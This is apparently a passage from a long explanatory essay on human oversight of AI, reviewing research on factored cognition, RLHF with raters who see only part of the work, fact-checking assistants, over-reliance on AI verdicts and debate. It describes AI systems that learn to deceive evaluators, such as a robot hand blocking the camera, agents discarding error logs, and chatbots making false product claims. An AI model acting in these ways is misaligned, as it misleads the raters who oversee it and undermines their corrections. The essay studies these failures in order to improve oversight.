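The best reply in the thread is that the high-bandwidth group only has to do a limited amount of work. A group of 10^20 might be likely to fail while a group of 10^15 is not, and the smaller group might still be large enough to produce a good design. For example, if each member had an independent one-in-10^18 chance of letting an attack in, the smaller group would have about a 0.1% chance of failing, while the larger one would almost certainly fail. However, nobody has measured the real chance, and the failures would be far from independent if an adversary chose the inputs.

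### What Ought tried

The research organisation Ought tested whether a group of people could solve a problem that no member had seen in full. In these experiments on factored cognition, each participant got a fragment of the problem and a few minutes to work on it. Ought later turned to factored evaluation, in which the group judges an answer that someone else has supplied, and in 2020 it worked on having people evaluate arguments one step at a time. Factored evaluation is closer to what raters do, but it is also more open to attack, because training a model on the group's verdicts can lead to reward hacking.

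The forum question *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* says that the attempts at factored cognition failed, that Ought became largely inactive, and that the failure made many people pessimistic about the whole idea. The question offers no results to support this and received no comments. Its author suspects that the problem was Ought's emphasis on pieces that people could finish quickly, which iterated amplification doesn't require. That may be a good defence of the high-bandwidth version, whose overseers can have up to a day, but it does little for the low-bandwidth version, whose overseers would read far less than Ought's participants presumably did.

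Even a clear failure of this kind would be evidence about what such groups can do, not about whether small inputs make them harder to manipulate. To test that, researchers would need attackers who know how the group works, and a comparison group that reads longer messages and faces equally determined attackers. Liam Donovan suggested part of such a test in the discussion of Wei Dai's objection. A malicious expert would recommend deceptive actions in a simulated environment, and the group would have to detect every one without any member knowing the context. He was told that the test would be interesting but that there were no plans to run it. Nobody appears to have run it since.

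## What does a model learn when its rater cannot see everything?

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the raters to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives this as an example of training that produces behaviour that tricks evaluators.

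The hand didn't need a plan to trick people. Training starts from random movements, and some of these presumably lined the hand up with the object. Raters preferred those clips to ones where the hand was nowhere near the object, so training made such movements more common. Lining up got the same approval that a real grasp would have.

The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which gave raters more information about depth. The same training method had taught another simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Raters could judge the backflip from a flat picture, which shows whether a body has turned over but not how far a hand is from an object. Partial observability, where a rater sees only part of what the system did or of the result, therefore matters most when the unseen part determines whether the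 work is good.

### Looking good and being good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what training does in general when raters have a partial view. For example, ChatGPT users could rate an answer without seeing the web pages behind it. In the paper's model, the agent sees everything and the rater sees only some of it. The rater forms a belief about what might have happened, averages the value of the possibilities, and tends to prefer the work with the higher average. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it produces the agent whose work looks best to the rater.

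Write J for the true value that an agent achieves on average and J_obs for the value that raters think it achieves. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate its work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

An agent can raise J_obs by doing better work, by increasing the overestimates or by reducing the underestimates. Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing the trained agent with the best possible one:

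- Deceptive inflation: raters overestimate the trained agent more than the best one (E⁺ is higher), and its work looks better to them (J_obs is higher).
- Overjustification: raters underestimate the trained agent less than the best one (E⁻ is lower), but its work is actually worse (J is lower).

Overjustification is a strange fault because it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning what to do next. If they spend the whole hour proving how much they did, the advisor learns more about the past week but the project suffers.

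The main theorem compares an agent trained on a partial view with a truly best agent. If the trained agent is not itself among the truly best, and the best agent is not among those that look best, the trained agent has at least one of these faults. It has a higher J_obs than the best agent but a lower J, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. That requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

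The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It doesn't establish how large the fault will be, and it doesn't apply if the agent that looks best is also the best, as may have been the case with the backflip.

### A failed installation

One example in the paper shows how much can depend on what raters infer from missing output. An agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log of the results. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, a successful CUDA installation earns 10 more, and a failed one loses 5. The agent can stop after the drivers, try to install CUDA normally, or add an instruction that discards any error messages. Suppose the rater would take off 1 more point for a failure that the agent concealed.

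If the log confirms the drivers and doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or it may have concealed a failure, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely will value the work at −2. If a failure appears in the log, the total is −4. Concealing a failure therefore raises the rater's estimate by 2 points while lowering the true total by 1.

The table gives the average values for two situations. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that silence conceals a failure. In the second, CUDA installs successfully 10% of the time, and the rater thinks that chance is 90%.

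| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value (50% success) | Value to the rater (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Value to the rater (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first situation, the agent should try to install CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF teaches it to discard the errors because that looks better to the rater, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, the agent should stop, but the suspicious rater assumes that an agent with nothing to report is probably concealing something. RLHF then teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will nearly always fail, because the log will at least show the failure, which is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues found both behaviours when they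 trained agents in these situations on the choices of a simulated rater.

More suspicion would help in the first situation, but the rater would need a lot of it. If a concealed failure scores r points lower than an open one, discarding errors looks better until the rater's suspicion reaches 5/(5 + r). That threshold is 83% in this example, and it would be 50% if r were 5. If the rater penalises concealed and open failures equally, only certainty is enough. In the second situation, no level of suspicion makes the agent stop, which is the right behaviour. Below 83% it discards errors, and above 83% it attempts the installation openly.

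Raters can also be too quick to assume success when a log shows no error. In another example, the log shows an error if the installation of NumPy, a Python library, fails, but normally shows nothing if it succeeds. The installation works half the time. When the simulated rater was 90% sure that silence meant success, the agent learned to skip the installation, since it could get most of the credit without risking a visible failure. When the rater was only 10% sure, the agent learned to install NumPy with long, detailed logs that the rater would have preferred not to read.

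### Correcting for what raters miss

Developers might try to correct for the raters' partial view afterwards. If they knew exactly what raters believe after each observation, they could ask which goals would explain the raters' choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the two examples. It led to the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those results to luck.

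Sometimes the ratings don't contain enough information to identify the rater's goal. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so developers can infer only an average value for the two cases from the rater's choices. Many goals fit those choices, including some that reward discarding errors, and more ratings of the same kind can't distinguish them. Developers would also need an accurate account of the raters' beliefs, but these differ from person to person, and in a complicated task people don't form beliefs about every possible course of events. Lang and colleagues suggest that developers could combine cheap ratings based on a partial view with a few expensive ones based on a full view, or let raters question the agent about what they can't see.

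Real raters don't know exactly how an agent behaves, so they have to guess from what it lets them see. If they did know, and reasoned perfectly, they could give correct feedback without seeing anything, because they could calculate the average value of the agent's work.

The model leaves out an important part of real oversight, which is persuasion by the agent. What the rater sees depends on what happened, not on what the agent says about it. Lang and colleagues mention a hypothetical AI system that manages someone's investments and falsely assures them that the value is rising, but their theorem doesn't cover such a system. It shows that missing source material can cause trouble even if nobody tries to persuade the rater.

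### Three minutes with a story

The experiment by Wen and colleagues included both problems, and for about a year it was the best evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The team recruited 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. It also recruited 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

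| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgments that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

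False positives rose by up to 24.1 percentage points on the questions and by 18.3 on the programs, but raters didn't become careless. They used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the model was trained. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. One of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

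Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment. Those models became more correct, and false positives rose much less. On the questions, their arguments were generally unconvincing and left raters unsure. Raters did better with these models under the same time limit, which suggests that the limit did not cause the original increase in false positives by itself. Something about the original reward had led the model to argue convincingly for wrong answers.

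### The reward model that never saw the story

For the reading questions, at least, the likely cause is that the reward model had no access to the story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They wanted to extend the experiment and began by rerunning the original code with the general reward model. Like Wen and colleagues, they saw training reward rise and accuracy fall slightly. But their trained models each gave a single letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the model that the original team had released as the starting point for training answered B to 88.5% of questions.

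The reason was in the code, which gave the reward model the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. The reward model could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The people in the experiment, unlike the reward model used in training, had the story.

The model in training couldn't see much of each story either, because the code cut it to a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, both the full and shortened stories and asked whether the short version was enough to settle the question. The answer was no for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. A model that answered the other 12% or so correctly and guessed the rest would be right about 56% of the time. Trying to be right would therefore earn it little extra reward, and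 it could invent quotations without penalty because the reward model couldn't check them.

Viewed as a restriction on raters, the training hid nearly all the source material but left the persuasive content visible. This combination is especially bad because such a judge can't favour true answers over equally plausible false ones, so it can only teach the model to sound plausible.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with three changes:

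- Both the reward model and the model in training received the full story.
- Llama 3.1, a newer model from Meta with room for long texts, replaced Llama 2.
- The model had to give its reasoning before its answer, and the reward model had more detailed instructions.

This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The training reward also rose, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

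But the researchers had made all three changes at once, so they ran a control. They kept the new model and the new instructions, but withheld the story from the reward model again and cut it short for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is strong evidence that access to the story produced most of the improvement. Yet the reward hacking did not come back, as accuracy didn't fall the way it had with the older model.

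The control shows that the missing and shortened stories don't fully explain the reward hacking, although the reanalysis's summary attributes it entirely to them. Removing the stories again should then have restored the reward hacking, but it didn't. The newer model or the new instructions must have mattered too, and the researchers didn't have the computing budget to find out which. Part of the disagreement is also about how to define reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the reward goes up and accuracy goes down. A broader definition would also include a model that earns more and more reward while still guessing.

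Chandna and colleagues also reran only one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward model. They argue that the other reward model for questions must have the same flaw, since it was not given the story either, but they did not test this. In the programming setting, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Most importantly, they did not repeat the study with people. Nobody has shown that readers given three minutes would be harder to mislead after the corrected training, although a model that is right 72% of the time would at least give them fewer wrong answers to accept.

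### Bug or realistic supervision?

Chandna and colleagues call the missing stories bugs. The original team told them that limited information was part of the design. Real people don't have time to check a long article for every answer they rate, so the reward model was not given the article either. Judges in earlier studies of debate had not seen the whole story either. The team defended the shortened stories by saying that popular training software commonly cuts texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading laboratories can.

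The reply is reasonable about raters, since someone with three minutes and a 5,000-token story has to take much of the argument on trust. But the judges in those earlier studies had help that the reward model lacked, including a tool that marked which quotations came from the text and, in some versions, an opponent who could object. The limits on raters' time also don't explain why the model in training should see so little of the story. That model mostly had no way of knowing the right answer, whereas people who worry about RLHF usually imagine one that knows it and learns to argue for whatever gets approved. The original paper never mentioned these choices, so readers took it to be about standard training.

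Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they argue that the experiment can't be used to estimate how strong that incentive is in normal RLHF. Their criticism doesn't undermine the finding that readers who had the story accepted 70% of the wrong answers from a model that had learned from a judge without it. But the experiment now looks less like evidence that training on human judgments is dangerous in itself, and more like evidence that it is dangerous to train on the judgments of someone who can't check the answers. That is a reason to worry about hiding source material from raters.

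### Showing raters what happens next

Raters can be given the full text only when a text settles the question. But much of what people want from AI is advice, and its quality depends on what happens when they follow it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping chatbot that has access to a table of products and their features, while the customer can't see the table and has to ask. Customers who rate the chatbot as soon as the conversation ends are rating their expectations, which the chatbot has just shaped. One chatbot trained on such ratings told a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution that two of the options had it, when none did.

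Unlike the model with the shortened stories, this chatbot usually had the truth available. The customer lacked the source material, and training still pushed the chatbot towards false claims. As training went on, satisfaction rose and the real value of the advice fell. This is probably better evidence for the danger that concerned Wen and colleagues than their own reading experiment, although a language model simulated the raters in training.

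Liang and colleagues propose a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which delays the rating. After the conversation, the customer decides what to buy, and a model of the world simulates the result, such as whether the television has the required resolution. The rater gives a score only after seeing this result.

It works because the chatbot's description of a product can influence what the customer buys, but not what happens afterwards in the simulation. An exaggeration that leads to a bad purchase now lowers the score. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even if the simulation makes mistakes, because the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. That removes the incentive to create false hopes, but not every incentive to exploit the simulation. If the simulation consistently overrated one brand, for example, training would favour a chatbot that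 recommended it.

To test the chatbots, the researchers recruited 200 people and gave each a shopping task with a particular requirement. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. A purchase that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

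| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Right after the conversation, people liked the two chatbots almost equally. But those who used the one trained on immediate ratings would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. Their first ratings had no significant correlation with how good their decisions were, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no warning. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, higher ratings did go with better decisions. Training with hindsight also helped beyond shopping. It raised the average score on a set of tests for made-up facts from the original model's 0.44 to 0.50, while the model trained on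 immediate ratings scored 0.43.

The raters in this method still see little. In the version that produced the chatbot for the human study, they learned the result of the customer's decision but not everything in the product table. A single fact can be enough if it is the one that matters and the chatbot can't influence which fact is shown or how it is worded. In simulated shopping, ratings matched real value more closely when raters also received the rest of the information.

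Simulating consequences for raters requires facts that somebody can supply. A product table shows whether a television has 8K resolution, but no such table exists for a long research report, or for a program with a security flaw that people may not discover for years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages. The people in their study also didn't do the rating that trained the chatbots, so we don't yet know how human raters would respond to simulated consequences, or how often they would believe a wrong simulation.

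## Which parts of an AI assistant's help should a rater see?

When no product table exists, an AI assistant may still find the facts that a rater needs. But an assistant that has searched the web about a claim can also explain what the results imply, give a verdict and state how confident it is. The quotations it finds are source material, while its explanation and verdict are closer to persuasive content because they argue for the assistant's conclusion. Developers can show raters any combination of these parts. To find out which combination works best, Jain and colleagues gave ten groups of raters the same task and varied what the assistant showed them.

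### Taking a fact-checker apart

The raters checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, that the team had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
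2. It searched the web for pages that supported or contradicted each claim.
3. It selected the most relevant quotations, which a program checked word for word against the search results.
4. It explained what the quotations implied about each claim.
5. It gave an overall verdict.

The team ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, threw out badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict among the rest. The confidence score was the share of outputs that agreed with this verdict.

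Over all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, so people had little to add on most sentences. The team let the assistant decide whenever its confidence was above 62%, which left 280 difficult sentences for people. On those, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unassisted raters was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the work this way raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%.

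The main experiment tested whether the assistant could still help people with sentences that it often got wrong. It had ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without the assistant, and the other nine saw different parts of its output.

### Quotations without a verdict

The table shows how often raters were right about the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | All sentences | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
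|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of that plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| All of that plus the confidence score | No significant change | 84% | Significantly worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

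The paper gives the unassisted score as 69.3% in a caption but 67.3% in the detailed results. Only 67.3% is consistent with the other two figures in its row. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

Raters who saw the quotations did 8 percentage points better than unassisted raters when the assistant was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts did about 15 points better than unassisted raters when the assistant was right, but about 16 points worse when it was wrong. Since it was wrong about 40% of these sentences, most of the benefit disappeared. These raters over-relied on the assistant even though the quotations and search results were on the same screen.

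Verdicts seem to have misled people most when a confidence score or reasoning made them more convincing. Both combinations caused significant over-reliance. Showing the verdict alone, or the reasoning without the verdict, also lowered accuracy when the assistant was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Raters who saw only the search results, without the quotations, did about as well as raters with no help, and they took longer over each sentence than any other group. Selecting the quotations was apparently the useful part of the assistant's work, so a developer who withheld everything the assistant had chosen would lose the benefit.

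One reason the quotations did no harm may be that a wrong verdict doesn't always come from bad evidence. The assistant might find the right page and misread it, and a rater who sees the page without the misreading may still read it correctly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they divided the sentences by the final verdict and didn't check whether each quotation was sound.

The experiment provides better evidence that reasoning and verdicts do harm than that quotations help. If reasoning and verdicts had no effect on the sentences the assistant got wrong, a drop as large as the one observed would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments. The corresponding probability for the overall gain from quotations was 2.3%. But the team compared nine displays with the same unassisted group, and nine independent comparisons would produce at least one result that striking by chance about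 19% of the time. The quotations group also did not do significantly better than most of the other assisted groups.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make raters more careful by offering some new groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus didn't prevent over-reliance on the assistant's reasoning and verdicts. It did seem to help unassisted raters on the sentences the assistant got wrong, where their accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%. With the bonus, raters who saw quotations scored 72.4% overall and unassisted raters scored 68.9%, a difference that was no longer significant.

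### Raters with more practice

Quotations looked even better in a follow-up round, in which several raters judged each sentence by majority vote. When the assistant handled the easy sentences and raters with quotations handled the difficult ones, accuracy on the full set reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the original unassisted raters. However, this round was open to all earlier participants, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

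A later wave of experiments makes this more likely. By then, unassisted raters scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Showing raters quotations no longer helped significantly. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence scores, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than those working alone. The raters had improved and the assistant apparently hadn't, so they had less to learn from it but could still be misled.

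A developer therefore can't keep the same display for years, because both raters and assistants change. The choice also depends on which sentences people judge. Some of the fuller displays did better than quotations alone on sentences where the assistant was more confident and more often right. This fits the earlier numerical example, in which hiding a persuasive explanation looked worse as the AI system improved. Researchers who developed this line of work have left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. They plan to spend their first six months building better judges, which may be people, AI systems or a mixture.

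### Explanations in place of sources

The idea of showing evidence without the AI's explanation is older than the DeepMind experiments. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge claims written to fool fact-checkers. Half of the claims were false. One group saw only the claim. The other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, both of these, or a pair of ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT had access to the same ten passages, and its single explanations reached the right verdict 78% of the time.

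| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who saw explanations were about as accurate overall as people who saw passages (74% and 73%), but they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. This gives a developer with a limited budget a strong reason to prefer explanations. When the explanation was wrong, however, people were less accurate than if they had guessed at random.

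Adding the passages to the explanation didn't solve the problem. People who had both took 2.7 minutes, so they were presumably reading the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 54% for people who had only passages. With just 16 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance, though it agrees with what Jain and colleagues found with a newer model and more raters.

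Showing people ChatGPT's explanations for both sides of a claim reduced over-reliance but removed much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. ChatGPT could invent convincing support for a false claim. It argued, for example, that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins, when he ranked fifth. People mostly chose whichever side argued better, although in about a quarter of cases they noticed that both sides gave the same answer.

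In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and a third saw an AI explanation without the article.

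| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Share of all answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (false positives) | About 26% | About 19% | About 60% |

The last two rows are calculations from the averages above them. The three groups didn't differ significantly in accuracy, but people with the explanation accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with the passages. The explanation group also rarely rejected a right answer, which offset most of the effect on their average accuracy. A developer who measured only accuracy would see a small drop in it and a large saving in time.

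In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the share of accepted answers that were wrong works out at about 9% with passages, 11% with the full article and 21% with the explanation. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) calls this share "false trust". In that paper's own experiment, where people had a stake in judging correctly, false trust was very high with explanations that argued only for the AI's answer, and lowest with explanations that gave both the merits and the faults of the answer.

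Two details of the experiment by Irons and colleagues probably made the explanations more misleading. The researchers asked the AI to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so participants mistook a one-sided argument for an assessment. Participants also had no article to compare the explanation with. They didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than other people rated the passages or the article, but they did put more trust in the AI that had supposedly produced the answers.

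Short passages have drawbacks too. For simple facts, such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation, and somewhat more accurate than people with the passages, though the second difference was not significant. People with passages also accepted fewer of these answers, perhaps because they couldn't confirm every part and preferred to reject. That would reduce false positives but increase false negatives.

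### Evidence one click away

The least worrying results come from *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), in which 208 people evaluated an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims. Everyone saw the verdict, a certainty percentage and two boxes they could open to see the evidence. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. People could either use the verdict or choose to do more research.

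People used 35.5% of wrong verdicts when they had no explanation, 39.5% when they had an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% when they had an explanation of the uncertainty. These differences were not significant. But the explanations reduced how much people read. Without one, 83% opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

This experiment contradicts the DeepMind results less than it seems to. All three groups saw a verdict and a certainty score, which was enough to cause over-reliance among the raters in Jain and colleagues' study. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding an explanation to a verdict, and didn't test whether people would have done better without the verdict.

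The pilot sessions may be more informative about that. At first, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation. The researchers wanted to study the AI's influence, so they changed the question and limited people to five minutes per claim. The pilot was small, but it suggests that raters with short, relevant documents and enough time may not need the AI's opinion hidden from them.

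### Starting from the AI's answer

Raters often have to see the AI's conclusion, because that is what they are judging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people see an answer from an AI they know is usually right. They chose questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that participants would know little about the subjects.

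In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants couldn't use outside sources. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups did worse than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. Reading both arguments significantly improved accuracy only on questions that the model had got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on the other questions. But they had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs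 repeating.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 40 of these, they exposed inconsistencies in the model's answers, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model simply switched to supporting the right answer.

The second study gave people access to source material and much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or about 16 hours per person. The freelancers first read an answer and an argument from GPT-4, a stronger model that was also right 75% of the time. Half of them received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

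The group with the list of suggested questions was right 73% of the time, and the group without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. More troublingly, research made people more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong. This was still true in the second wave of the study, when people earned an extra $15 for nearly every question they got right.

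Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. People may have become more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed part of it. A wrong argument can contain many true statements, so a rater who checks them one by one could find plenty of support without reaching the mistake.

However, the study doesn't establish that seeing the answer first caused the problem. That would require randomly assigning some people to do their research before seeing it. Ten other people did the task without any AI help and were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as the 106 people in the main study. Two of the ten did better than all 106, and two did worse than nearly all of them. This group was too small to be conclusive and wasn't randomly assigned, but its results don't suggest that hiding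 the model's answer would have raised the average.

These results are less encouraging than those of Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people working with an AI model did better than either the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the earlier data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. A repeat of the experiment showed the same pattern. There was no such relationship on reading questions.

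They suggest that people may simply have answered when they knew the answer and accepted the model's view when they didn't. This strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it stops working once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts only weakly support this explanation, because difficult questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat the 2022 result as proof that people can find a model's errors by questioning it.

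### Assistants trained to mislead

Nobody in these studies trained an assistant to win approval for wrong answers. Jain and colleagues trained theirs on careful human fact-checks and taught it to look for evidence both for and against a claim. Irons and colleagues came closer to testing an adversarial assistant by asking a model to justify false answers, but it sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. A model rewarded in training for persuading people, like the one Wen and colleagues studied, would be less likely to reveal that its answer was wrong. It might also avoid contradicting itself, so people could no longer expose it by looking for inconsistencies.

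An explanation can be dangerous even if it doesn't come from such a model. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 AI judges on questions about images, keeping the answers the same and changing the explanations. On average, ordinary explanations that sounded plausible misled the judges about as much as deliberately persuasive ones. People may react differently, but the high false positive rate in Irons and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can mislead them too, even without special training.

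Hiding explanations and verdicts would remove this kind of persuasion, but an adversary could still choose the quotations. Jain and colleagues' quotation checker could detect an invented sentence but not a missing one. As in the earlier example of five candidate quotations, a system can often support a wrong answer without inventing anything. The raters' 64.0% accuracy when the assistant was wrong therefore measures how well they cope with an honest assistant's mistakes. They would probably do worse if the quotations were deliberately selected to mislead them.

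In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages happened to lack some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on those claims. An adversary would deliberately leave out the most important evidence on the questions where it wanted the rater to be wrong.

A developer could reduce the danger by having a simple program choose the passages. Irons and colleagues used a keyword search whose query included the AI's answer, so a wrong answer could influence which paragraphs appeared. People shown those paragraphs still accepted the fewest wrong answers of any group, perhaps because the program was not rewarded for getting answers accepted. But an AI system with information about how the search worked might learn to word its answers to match a misleading paragraph. Raters who can search for themselves have some protection against this, as they did in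 the DeepMind experiments, but someone judging an agent from a private log may have no other source to check.

This would be fairly easy to test directly. Researchers could train an assistant to choose genuine quotations that make raters accept wrong answers, then compare the raters who see them with people who work alone and with people who use a keyword search. They could also add a second assistant to quote whatever the first one left out.

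## How well can a judge decide a debate without reading the source?

Debate gives a second assistant a reason to quote whatever the first one left out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems that know more than the people judging them. The two debaters are equally capable, and the one the judge picks earns the reward. This encourages honesty only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not be true when the judge can't look up the facts.

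### A story the judge can't open

Most of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, typically science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Two debaters read the story and argue for one answer each. The judge sees only their arguments and the short quotations they choose. The stories are invented, so general knowledge is little help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right before 91% of the debates.

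In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), software checked the debaters' quotations against the story. It marked exact matches as verified and everything else as unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified quotations. Like the checker in the DeepMind study, this software can't detect what a debater leaves out, so the opponent has to point it out.

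Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst case of RLHF, where a model that has learned to sound right may argue as well for a false answer as for a true one.

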